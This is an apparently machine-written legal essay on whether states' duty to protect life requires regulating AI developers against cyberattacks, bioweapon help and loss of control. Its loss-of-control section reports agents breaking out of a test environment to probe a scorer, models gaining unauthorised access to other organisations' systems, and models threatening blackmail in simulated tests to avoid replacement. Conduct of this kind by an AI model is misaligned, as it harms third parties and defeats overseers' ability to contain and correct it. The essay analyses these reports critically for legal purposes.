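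Three leading developers already treat this threat as a real possibility, which is good evidence that it is "reasonably foreseeable" even on the stricter reading. The Human Rights Committee also expects states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. The claimant has the stronger argument here, though a tribunal that gave great weight to the trial could reasonably disagree.

It is less clear whether the framework duty covers AI development for this reason. The state would argue that the dangerous activity is work with pathogens, which it already controls. Some AI systems can watch a user's experiment on video and suggest what went wrong, so it would be less convincing for the state to add that a chatbot is no more a biological hazard than a textbook. A stronger objection is that rules for frontier developers would miss many of the specialised tools that biologists use. In one study that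 Bengio and colleagues report, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anybody could copy them. This doesn't release a state from the duty, but it makes it harder to show that the duty requires regulating a handful of large companies.

The operational duty fails unless the authorities know of a particular plot or group.

### A loss of human control

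Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 they concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations might miss dangerous capabilities.

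A claimant would argue that the summer's events have made the February assessment out of date. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, an incident Gizmodo connects with the one at Hugging Face. In tests set in fictional companies, models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. The World Internet Conference also cites tests in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop.

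These are real failures of control, but they fall some way short of the danger the claimant has to prove. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. The World Internet Conference attributes the breaches in Anthropic's case to badly configured test environments. The blackmail was simulated. None of this shows that a system could resist everyone trying to stop it, or would have the means to kill people on a large scale. After the incidents, the World Internet Conference still classed real-world exposure to catastrophic risk as limited and its likelihood as uncertain.

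The remaining evidence would have to come from expert opinion, and the experts disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee publicly put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* in The Straits Times.

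Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported that same month. If he is right, the models that companies are now scaling up will not turn into the systems that people fear most, although they could still break into a power company. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for calculating the risk. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group, so a court could not dismiss them as outsiders to the field.

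Forecasts of timing don't help the claimant much either. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as AI that is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming AGI arrives this century, was 2050. The institute believes its experts have been substantially underestimating progress, and a system could become dangerous well before it met that definition. But in *Billy* even ten to fifteen years was too far off.

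The survey is good evidence that the danger should not be dismissed as a fantasy, since so many specialists take it seriously. But respondents were giving personal estimates of something nobody has observed, and a judge can't establish a fact by averaging them. In *Bordes*, controversy among scientists counted against the claimants. Under the more recent approach in *Cannavacciuolo*, it would count in favour of a duty to investigate, which is probably the most that this evidence can support under the framework duty. Mass death through loss of control is arguably a reasonably foreseeable threat, because serious people foresee it and give reasons, though it is still difficult to say whether that is enough to satisfy the word "reasonably". The evidence does not meet the test for the operational duty, because the authorities cannot identify a system that poses the danger now.

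A claimant could strengthen this case by alleging a risk of fatal accidents, which would not require proof that humanity might lose control of AI for good. Agents that broke into a software platform to complete a task might, in the same way, disable a hospital's network without anybody intending it. That failure of control could kill people, and the evidence for it is close to the evidence for the cyberattack.

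The table gives the likely results of the legal tests, based on the evidence as of 2026. "Met" means that the duty arises, whether or not the state has fulfilled it.

| Threat | Operational duty | Framework duty | Reasonably foreseeable threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attack on essential services | Failed on general warnings; met if the authorities know of an attack on a particular service | Probably met for models with the most advanced cyber capabilities | Met |
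| AI help with a biological weapon | Failed without a known plot | Arguable; the state already controls work with pathogens | Arguable, with the better case for the claimant |
| Loss of control ending in mass death | Failed | Arguable, mainly as a duty to investigate | Arguable, but experts dispute whether the danger exists |

### What governments know

Ignorance can help a state under all three tests, unless it ought to have known better. On AI, few governments could now plead ignorance.

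More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to Bengio and colleagues. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), published a summary on its website and named its own representative on the panel. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. That omission would not help Washington much, since after *Brincat* a government should keep up with published science on a hazard, and the leading American developers publish their findings in any case. (The United States isn't bound by European judgments, but the Human Rights Committee could adopt the same reasoning.)

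The advisers gave technical feedback, and the report does not commit their governments to its conclusions. It does prove that those governments received a warning that cyber misuse was growing, but it also says that current systems could not yet escape human control. A claimant who relies on the report to show that a state knew about cyber misuse must also accept what it says about loss of control.

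United Nations officials have since given blunter warnings. In February 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, expressed concern about inequality, bias and real-world harm (Sharma 2026, *UN rights chief*). In June his office published a study of states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes human rights due diligence as the study's central idea.

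On 7 September, UN rights chief Volker Türk addressed the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states that is separate from the expert Human Rights Committee. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) sided with people in the industry who fear that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He called a system "too powerful" if it can break out of a test or resort to blackmail to avoid being switched off. He asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification and agreed red lines. He did not explain how the catastrophe would happen. In *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*, Farge quotes a spokeswoman for his office who spoke of damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions and cited the Hugging Face incident.

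A week later Türk sent an open letter to states and AI companies. He wrote that the few states hosting leading developers have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable, as Global Issues reported in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He listed the right to life among the rights under threat and called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". According to Newsbeast's Greek report *ΟΗΕ*, he also warned that whole populations could lose drinking water and heating, and that AI was weakening the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction.

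The letter is useful to a claimant because it connects AI with the right to life and went directly to governments. A state that received it would struggle to say later that nobody had raised the matter. The letter adds little proof of the danger itself, because Türk was relying on what people in the industry had already said. His view of the states' obligation also carries less legal weight than a general comment by the Human Rights Committee. The High Commissioner can advise and criticise governments, but he lacks the Committee's authority in interpreting the ICCPR. The United States had disengaged from the council the year before and opposed his second term, so his office alone is unlikely to persuade it.

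Developers are better sources for the facts. OpenAI announced the Critical rating, Anthropic published its warning about Mythos 5, and both companies disclosed their agents' break-ins. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down enough to develop safeguards. A state might object that companies exaggerate the power of their products, or want rules that would hold back their rivals. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American technological superiority. That suspicion is fair for an essay on policy, but less convincing for a safety rating that restricts whom OpenAI can sell to, or for a company's admission that its agents hacked somebody else's servers.

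### Does acknowledging a risk make it real?

In 2023, before any of these incidents, a writer on an online forum argued that the United States was already violating Article 6 of the ICCPR. The United States had ratified the treaty in 1992, and private companies on its territory were openly trying to build AGI. The writer's main evidence that the government knew of the danger was the White House's 2023 update of its national strategic plan for AI research. One sentence in the plan listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among the remaining long-term risks.

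From this the writer argued that the government must have been aware of the risk, because it had put the risk in an official document, and that the threat was foreseeable, because the government also knew that companies were working towards AGI. The writer concluded that the government's failure to introduce licensing and supervision was a breach, because both were well within its power. The writer also claimed that the threat would satisfy even the stricter standard of a "real and immediate" risk, and that it had become real when ChatGPT was released, because that was when the public and policymakers began to take AGI seriously.

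The first step is sound if the document used "existential risk" to mean a risk to life. It probably did, although the term also covers outcomes in which few people die. The writer noticed this problem and cited the British government's use of the term to mean a danger of death, which is reasonable but indirect support.

The later steps conflate knowledge of a risk with its existence, but a claimant under *Osman* has to prove both. The methane in Istanbul would have exploded even if the experts had never written their report. If a ministry lists an asteroid strike in its register of national risks, its officials have thought about the risk, but a strike is no more likely than before. The White House sentence even counts against immediacy, since it describes the risk as long-term.

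The argument about ChatGPT has the same flaw. A product launch can change what people believe about a danger, but only evidence bears on whether the danger is real. The launch may provide such evidence if the product can do things that experts thought impossible. The writer conceded that the risk was less obviously real because some respected experts dismissed the whole idea.

Another reason not to treat acknowledgement as proof is that governments that publish frank assessments of unlikely disasters would then be more exposed to claims than those that say nothing. The "ought to have known" standard reduces the advantage of saying nothing, but only where the evidence is good enough that a careful government would have found it.

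An official statement can still matter in court because it prevents the government from denying that it knew of the danger, and it may show that the government's own specialists examined the evidence and found the danger credible. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch state had accepted that climate change was dangerous, so the judges could concentrate on what the state should do. A single sentence in a research plan is a much smaller concession, and it doesn't show what evidence the officials had examined.

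The writer's argument would be easier to make today about a different danger. A claimant could rely on OpenAI's announcement about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, and ask what the United States had done to prevent a similar attack on a hospital. The claimant could then use what AI systems have done to prove that the risk exists, and would need the government's own words only to show that it knew.

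## How can a duty owed by states reach a private AI developer?

A state's duty to protect people from dangerous AI does not by itself require any company to change what it does. AI companies cannot join human rights treaties, and the European and Inter-American human rights courts hear complaints only against states. Lawyers have tried to reach a company in four ways: demanding that the state regulate it, arguing that its conduct counts as the state's own, appealing to international standards written for business, and suing it under national law.

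### Why the treaties bind states

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) confirms that the ICCPR's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", which means one private party can't rely on them against another. If a worker dies in an unsafe private factory, his widow may sue the owner for negligence under national law, but any claim she has under the ICCPR is against the state that failed to inspect the factory.

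Druzin and colleagues trace this structure to the idea that the state is the main threat to its citizens. States could have bound companies directly, as international criminal law binds individuals. A soldier can go to prison for a war crime even if his government ordered it. But when states founded the International Criminal Court in 1998, they gave it power to try only individuals, not companies. Druzin and colleagues therefore accept that AI companies currently have no duty under international human rights law to guard against existential risk.

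### The state's duty to regulate the company

The best-established route is a case against the state, rather than the company, for failing to control the company. The claimant must show that the company's activity poses a reasonably foreseeable threat to life and that the state did not take reasonable steps against it.

One example is *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay*, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2019. The case arose in Colonia Yerutí, a farming settlement of about 400 people. From 2005, large farms around it grew soybeans and sprayed them heavily with pesticides from tractors and light aircraft. Paraguayan law required a 100-metre buffer between sprayed fields and homes, but the growers planted up to the houses and rinsed their chemical tanks in the streams. Residents complained to ministries and prosecutors every planting season and never received a reply.

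Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a 26-year-old farmer, died on 6 January 2011 after several days of vomiting and fever, while on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. The following week, another 22 residents went to hospital with similar symptoms. Inspectors found banned pesticides in his household's well. That April a Paraguayan court ordered two government agencies to enforce the rules, but the spraying continued.

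The UN Human Rights Committee held that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat to life and that Paraguay had violated Article 6 with respect to both the dead man and the relatives who survived. Paraguay had objected that nobody had proved pesticide poisoning. The committee answered that prosecutors had requested an autopsy four times and nobody had carried one out. When the state alone has access to the relevant evidence and fails to refute an allegation, the committee may treat the allegation as well founded.

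The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021). The Miskito are an Indigenous people of Honduras and Nicaragua, and young Miskito men dive for lobster from commercial fishing boats. Captains made them dive as deep as 140 feet, often with poor equipment and no training. Divers who surface too quickly can get decompression sickness, and about 97% of the 9,000 divers had suffered some form of it. Of the 42 victims in the case, twelve had died after diving accidents and seven in a fire on a boat whose butane tank exploded. A sixteen-year-old disappeared after a boat owner abandoned him in a canoe as a punishment.

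The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found no fault with the safety regulations for diving that Honduras had issued in 2001, but it held that Honduras had violated the right to life because the authorities had not inspected the boats. The court added that states must make companies continuously assess risks to human rights and respond with effective, proportionate measures, but need not make them guarantee results.

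The decisions against Paraguay and Honduras largely fill the gap that *Öneryıldız* left about private operators, although the Paraguay decision is not binding and the Honduras one arose from a settlement. Honduras had already accepted responsibility, and both sides had asked the court to explain what states owe when companies are involved, so a government could fairly object that nobody had argued against the broader passages. But as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key take-aways from the Inter-American Court judgement on Miskito divers vs. Honduras* points out, the court had already stated the duty to regulate dangerous private businesses in an earlier case about a Brazilian fireworks factory.

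General Comment 36 makes it harder for a state to deny responsibility for a developer because of where the developer is headquartered. In paragraph 22, the Human Rights Committee asks states to protect people against foreign corporations operating on their territory. For Britain, this includes an American company's laboratory in London. The same paragraph also covers companies based in a state when their activities foreseeably endanger lives abroad, although claimants outside that state's borders face further obstacles.

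Paraguay and Honduras had good rules but did not enforce them, so the judges could compare what officials did with what national law required. In a country with no law on AI testing, a claimant would first have to persuade the court that a reasonable state would have passed one, which the Paraguayan farmers did not have to do.

The second difficulty is that an AI company controls the evidence, including its own test results, and the government may honestly reply that it has never seen them. Paraguay, by contrast, controlled the autopsy and the medical records. The claimant's best answer is that the government could have demanded the test results. Paraguay had no autopsy report either, and the committee held that against it.

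A judgment against the state would not bind the company. The developer would not have to do anything new until the state passed a law or enforced an existing one.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

If a claimant can attribute the company's conduct to the state, the state's negative obligation applies, and the state is responsible for that conduct as it would be for the conduct of its police. The claimant then does not need to argue that the state failed to supervise the company. Lawyers take the rules on attribution from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles cover only the responsibility of states, so this route can't make the company itself liable.

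Article 5 covers private bodies to which the law gives public powers, such as a firm that guards prisoners. The Human Rights Committee applies a similar rule to the right to life. If a state authorises a private body to use potentially lethal force, it must strictly limit and monitor the body's powers, and it remains responsible if the force violates Article 6. A company that operated armed drones for a police force would be covered. Training a general-purpose model is not a public power, even if a ministry later buys access to it.

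Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, who has studied how the article applies to cyberattacks, argues that these are three separate standards, so a claimant would need to satisfy only one.

Of the grounds for attributing private conduct to a state, control is the hardest to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court held that this support did not make the abuses attributable to the United States, which would have had to exercise effective control over the operations in which they occurred. Under that test, subsidising an AI company's data centres would not by itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state.

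A government contract can make a developer's conduct the state's only in the work the contract covers. Suppose a developer sells chatbot licences to a defence ministry for its office staff, and also agrees to attack an enemy's military network with AI agents on the ministry's orders. The attack is probably the state's conduct because the ministry ordered it, but the licences don't make the developer's other conduct the state's.

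The case is harder if the agents go beyond their orders and shut down a hospital. The official commentary on Article 8 distinguishes conduct incidental to a mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. A court might well treat the shutdown as incidental if the ministry had been warned that the agents could spread to connected systems. No tribunal appears to have applied this test to software that exceeded its instructions.

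Owning part of a company has little effect on whether a state is responsible for what the company does. The commentary treats a company as separate from the state even if the state owns it, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A government with a 10% stake and no say in the company's decisions would not be responsible for a dangerous release. A government that used its votes to force the release over the engineers' objections probably would be.

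A state's contracts with a developer, or shares in it, may help a claimant more under the duty to regulate than in attributing the developer's conduct to the state. A state with a director on the board may see test results that outsiders do not, and could hardly claim not to know about them. It would also have more ways to intervene than a state that could only legislate. But an ordinary commercial developer's conduct cannot be attributed to the state, because the company decides what to train and sell.

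### The corporate responsibility to respect

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. They have three parts: the state's duty to protect people from abuses by business, the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to a remedy for victims. The corporate responsibility applies to companies of every size and sector. Companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships.

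To do this, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, a management process in which it identifies how its work might harm people, acts to prevent or reduce the harm, and accounts for what it has done. This is different from the due diligence by which courts judge states.

Before training a model, a developer that followed the process would consider how people might use it to kill. It would test for those uses during development, fix the problems it found or withhold the model, and publish an account of its decisions. The principles expect more where the possible harm is more severe, which supports the argument about AI. They also cover a developer whose customer misuses the model, at least if the harm is directly linked to the product.

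A claimant who relies on the principles must show that the company ignored a risk it should have found, or did too little about one it did find. Showing this may embarrass the company, but as Druzin and colleagues point out, the principles impose no legal obligation, so each company decides how far to follow them. A company could follow the whole process carefully, conclude that its model might kill thousands of people, and release it anyway without breaking any rule of international law.

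The principles can still have legal effects through the duties of states. Under General Comment 36, states should take account of international standards of corporate responsibility when they regulate companies whose activities endanger people abroad. In *Miskito Divers*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states should adopt measures to ensure that businesses have due diligence processes. States must therefore secure due diligence even though it is voluntary for companies under the principles.

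The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, an expert panel that promotes the UN Guiding Principles, presented a report on AI to the Human Rights Council in 2025. Its chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, urged states to act as responsible "regulators, procurers, and deployers", according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. The working group found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws, but that the laws were fragmented and contained broad exceptions. It also said that businesses using another company's AI system "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities".

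The report focuses on buying and using AI. Jakulevičienė said states should rule out using it for remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. The report's advice can be useful to a hospital buying a diagnostic system, but less so to someone worried about what a developer will train next year.

States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014, when the Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft it. The 2023 draft would require states to make companies carry out human rights due diligence and to provide for legal liability. It would therefore strengthen the state's duty to regulate rather than place obligations directly on companies. Türk reaffirmed his support for the negotiations in November 2025, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*. But the talks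 have already lasted more than a decade, and a claimant could not count on the treaty being in place before developers build the AI systems that they themselves worry about.

### Claims against companies under national law

National law can make human rights binding on companies, which the treaties themselves do not. Under General Comment 31, each state may decide whether its courts apply the ICCPR directly. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which oversees a related treaty, notes that some countries let people sue businesses directly for violating the rights in that treaty. In other countries, a claimant may be able to rely on human rights when arguing how a court should interpret an ordinary legal rule, such as the duty not to injure others through carelessness.

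The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie used the second method against the oil company Shell. The Dutch civil code makes people liable for breaching unwritten rules of proper social conduct. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague used human rights, including the right to life, and the UN Guiding Principles to decide what that standard required of Shell, even though human rights treaties did not bind the company. It ordered Shell to reduce net emissions from its business and products by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

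An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions and that human rights helped to define the duty. But it found no scientific agreement on what percentage a company like Shell had to cut from the emissions of the products it sold. It also doubted that an order would help, because other companies could sell the same fuel if Shell stopped. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

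A similar claim against an AI developer would need a national rule broad enough to cover the danger, and evidence that a careful company would have acted differently. A court could probably accept that a developer owes some duty of care to people its model might kill. But a claimant who asked it to forbid models above a certain level of capability would face both of Shell's objections, because experts have not agreed on a safe level and a rival could train the model instead.

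A demand for testing would be easier to defend. Testing this company's model serves a purpose even if its competitors test nothing, and the court could compare the company's tests with those other leading developers already run.

A bolder possibility is that international law binds companies directly, an issue raised in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Three Eritrean workers sued Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, in British Columbia. They said that Eritrea's military conscription system had forced them to work at a gold mine in which Nevsun held a majority stake. Their claims relied partly on the prohibitions of slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity in customary international law, which forms part of Canadian common law. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial, arguing that these rules did not bind companies.

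The Supreme Court of Canada refused, by five votes to four, to throw out the claims against Nevsun based on customary law. The majority thought it at least arguable that a company could be liable for violating the most basic international norms. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Nevsun was liable or whether such a claim can succeed.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is itself part of customary law, which might support a similar claim against an AI developer. The claimant would have to prove both that this custom binds companies and that it covers the risk of harm from an AI model. The workers in *Nevsun* relied on prohibitions that everyone recognises, and they alleged that the abuse had already happened. International custom forbids arbitrary killing but contains no comparably clear rule against training a dangerous model or testing it badly.

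Legislators can settle such questions in advance. The European Union's 2024 corporate sustainability due diligence directive makes much of the process in the Guiding Principles legally binding. Its list of protected rights includes the right to life under Article 6 of the ICCPR. A supervisory authority can investigate a company that fails to look for serious harms, or finds them and does nothing.

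The EU has since weakened the directive. Under amendments agreed in December 2025, the rules cover EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above that amount in the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029. The amendments also removed the common EU rules on civil liability, so a victim's right to compensation will depend more on national law. According to UN News, Türk told the Geneva forum that governments' retreat from such laws was "worrying", though he did not single out the directive.

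A large foreign developer could fall within the directive because of its European sales. It would then have to look for risks to life in its own operations, which presumably include training models. The directive is less clear about what customers do with a model, because its rules on later stages of the supply chain focus on distribution, transport and storage. It also doesn't specify which capabilities a developer must test for. A regulator could penalise a company that never considered the risk of biological weapons, but would find it harder to prove that a particular test was too easy.

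### Should companies have direct duties under human rights law?

The case for placing duties directly on private developers is that a few of them now make decisions that may endanger far more people than most governments could. Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights law no longer reflects who holds power, because companies play such a large part in developing AI. A developer chooses what to train, knows the test results first and can stop a release within minutes. A legislature may need years to respond, and some governments may prefer not to if the company brings them tax revenue or military advantage.

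The present law is also lopsided. Companies can bring claims under the European Convention, so a developer could argue that a ban on its model violates its property rights. People who fear the model have no claim against the developer under the same treaty. Even in *Miskito Divers*, where the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called companies "primarily responsible" for behaving responsibly, only Honduras had to answer for the deaths.

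Defenders of the present structure first argue that it keeps decisions about risk under democratic control. Protecting life requires choices between safety and other goods, such as new medicines or cheaper electricity, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a company's directors. If a developer had its own duty to protect humanity, it might claim the authority to decide which countries could use its model or how much risk the public should accept. A government might also find it convenient to leave those decisions to the company and blame it afterwards.

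They also worry about legal certainty. The right to life requires states to take "appropriate" and "reasonable" measures, and courts can judge these because states have police, inspectors and the power to legislate, all of which a company lacks. If the same standard applied to a developer, it could not know before a release whether three months of testing was enough, and a judge might decide years later that it wasn't.

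Both arguments for leaving the duty with states are weaker against a narrow duty than against a broad one. A 1969 treaty on oil spills makes shipowners liable for pollution damage, subject to defined exceptions and financial limits. This liability doesn't give shipowners authority to govern the oceans, and insurers know what they are covering. A treaty could set similarly precise rules for AI developers, such as liability for deaths caused by a model released without specified tests.

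But states would have to write and ratify such a treaty, and national courts would probably have to enforce it. A government that refuses to regulate its AI companies is unlikely to join, so direct duties would be least available where claimants need them most. A government that is willing to act can impose equally precise duties by statute without waiting for other states.

### From the right to life to a safety test

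France, for example, has a framework duty under Article 2 of the European Convention to guard against the danger that an AI model helps somebody disable a French hospital's network. Article 2 does not mention software, so an engineer at an AI company could not learn from it what to do in practice.

The EU's AI Act, which applies in France and every other member state, is much more specific. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable effects on public health and safety. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

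To comply, the developer might build a copy of a hospital's network, remove the model's safeguards, and see whether it can break in and shut down the patient records. If it can, the engineers restore the safeguards and try to get round them. They might then have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or delay its release. The Act does not prescribe this exact experiment, so much depends on what evidence the developer and the regulator accept as adequate.

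The company can therefore comply with the AI Act while France fails to protect life. This could happen if the developer runs every test that the regulator expects, but none of them covers hospital networks, although France has been warned about the danger to them. France could not defend itself simply by saying that the EU wrote the rules, although the European Court has sometimes reviewed a state less strictly when it was carrying out EU obligations.

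California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing certain models, whether the models were reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, as Druzin and colleagues recount, though California enacted a different law on frontier AI the following year. The veto would not in itself excuse the United States under the ICCPR, because the UN Human Rights Committee holds a state responsible for the failures of every branch and level of its government. But the bill never became law, so it gave nobody a right to make a developer carry out the assessment.

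## What would the duty require of states on AI, and do present laws meet it?

No court has ruled on how the duty applies to AI, so the nearest guide is the European Court of Human Rights' list in *Öneryıldız* of what the framework duty requires. A lawyer could turn most of that list into rules for AI developers. Some would follow closely from decided cases, and others would be extrapolation.

### What the framework duty would mean for a developer

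The court requires rules on licensing and setting up the activity. A state can easily tell when a rubbish tip opens, but a developer trains a model for months, tests it and then releases it, so the state has to decide which step needs permission. Under a licensing system, the developer could not begin a large training run until a regulator had approved its safety plan, whereas a notification system would only require it to tell the regulator about the run beforehand.

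The case law supports some control before the danger reaches the public, but it does not establish that control must begin before training or that a state must choose licensing over notification. The best argument for starting early is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule that applied only once a company put a model on the market might not have covered them.

The rules must also cover security. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Checking customers' identities does little good if a criminal group has already stolen the weights. A developer also has to stop AI agents from leaving the environment in which it tests them. The European Court has never considered either problem, so a duty to require particular protections would have to be extrapolated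 from its existing case law. The extrapolation is not large, because a state that licensed an explosives store without checking its locks would have trouble defending its conduct.

Testing has a firmer basis. *Öneryıldız* requires procedures for identifying technical shortcomings, and in *Cannavacciuolo* the court treated investigating a risk as one of the most important parts of the duty. But the court's demand for independence applies to the inquiry after a death and doesn't extend to earlier inspections. The United States lets car makers certify that their own vehicles are safe, while European authorities approve each type of car before it can be sold. Few lawyers would say that the American system violates the right to life. A state could similarly let AI developers run their own tests if officials checked the results. The argument for outside testers is stronger if officials lack the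 skill to check them.

Decisions such as *Miskito Divers* establish that a state must keep supervising private businesses after it has written the rules. For AI this means monitoring a model after its release, because developers update their models and users find new things to do with them. Requiring states to have a power to halt training or withdraw a model would extend the case law only slightly, since supervision achieves little if the supervisor cannot stop anything. For an open-weight model, the state would have to use that power before release, because afterwards anybody can download the model and keep it.

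The public's right to information about a danger comes directly from *Öneryıldız* and *Tătar*, but it is less clear what a government should publish about AI. A family told about methane near their home can move, but a patient who learns that a model can find flaws in hospital software can do very little. The hospital can repair the flaws. Detailed test results might also help attackers, so a state could reasonably publish a summary and send the details to the hospitals.

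When a dangerous activity kills people, the authorities must open an independent inquiry. In *Kolyadenko*, the court also examined the official response to a flood in a case brought by survivors. Nobody's life appears to have been in danger in the Hugging Face attack, so a European state would probably not have had to open an inquiry into it. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because the next one may kill people. The same reasoning supports a duty to investigate near misses in AI, but this is an extrapolation.

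### The UN study of June 2026

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) published its non-binding study of AI on 18 June 2026. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that OHCHR presents due diligence as an old duty that already applies to AI. OHCHR takes its standard for that duty from the Inter-American Court's climate opinion.

OHCHR argues that some features of AI increase states' obligations. AI systems are hard to explain, and several agents may interact in ways nobody planned. A small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. Data suppliers, cloud companies and users may all be in different countries, so no single state oversees the whole system. According to García Salamanca, OHCHR holds that a state cannot plead ignorance of risks already documented in the scientific literature.

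The study is most useful to a claimant where there is little case law. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by a civil society project, reports that states must regulate developers as well as the organisations that use AI. OHCHR recommends independent audits and monitoring in real-world use, and wants supervisory authorities to have investigation and enforcement powers in higher-risk settings. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR also asks states to remove excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice.

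OHCHR's most far-reaching advice is that a state that cannot reduce the risks of an AI system in a high-risk setting should refrain from deploying the system or prohibit that use. García Salamanca thinks this precaution effectively makes the state prove that deployment is safe, which would go further than the International Court of Justice was willing to go in *Pulp Mills*. But the settings OHCHR lists are law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and the military, so the advice is easier to apply to a police force considering buying a facial-recognition system than to a company training a general-purpose model that no public authority commissioned.

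García Salamanca also criticises the study for leaving enforcement largely unexplored. OHCHR closes by inviting states to use its advisory services, but governments that do not want to regulate are unlikely to request them.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty could supply binding rules, which the study does not. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires a state only to address the risks in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. Each state declares whether it will apply the convention's main obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures".

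Norway chose to apply the convention's obligations and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The European Union will use its AI Act to apply the obligations to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, wording that does not mention developing them.

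The convention also has wide exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs are therefore exempt. The exception for testing could still matter, because an agent that escapes a test and enters other people's computers interferes with those people's rights.

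Under Article 16(4), each state must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses of AI if it considers those uses incompatible with human rights. This gives little support to calls for a pause in AI development, because it requires only an assessment and lets each state judge for itself which uses are incompatible. It also covers only uses of AI, so a state could comply without ever considering whether to halt a training run.

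The convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and then takes effect after a three-month waiting period. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including Britain and the United States, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

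### Present laws

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the framework duty. If a company trains a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or learns that it is going to, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company must also test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can order its own evaluation of a model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

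The Act's main weakness is that it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can ask about a model during training if the company intends to sell it in Europe. Its powers are less clear over a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to help build the next one.

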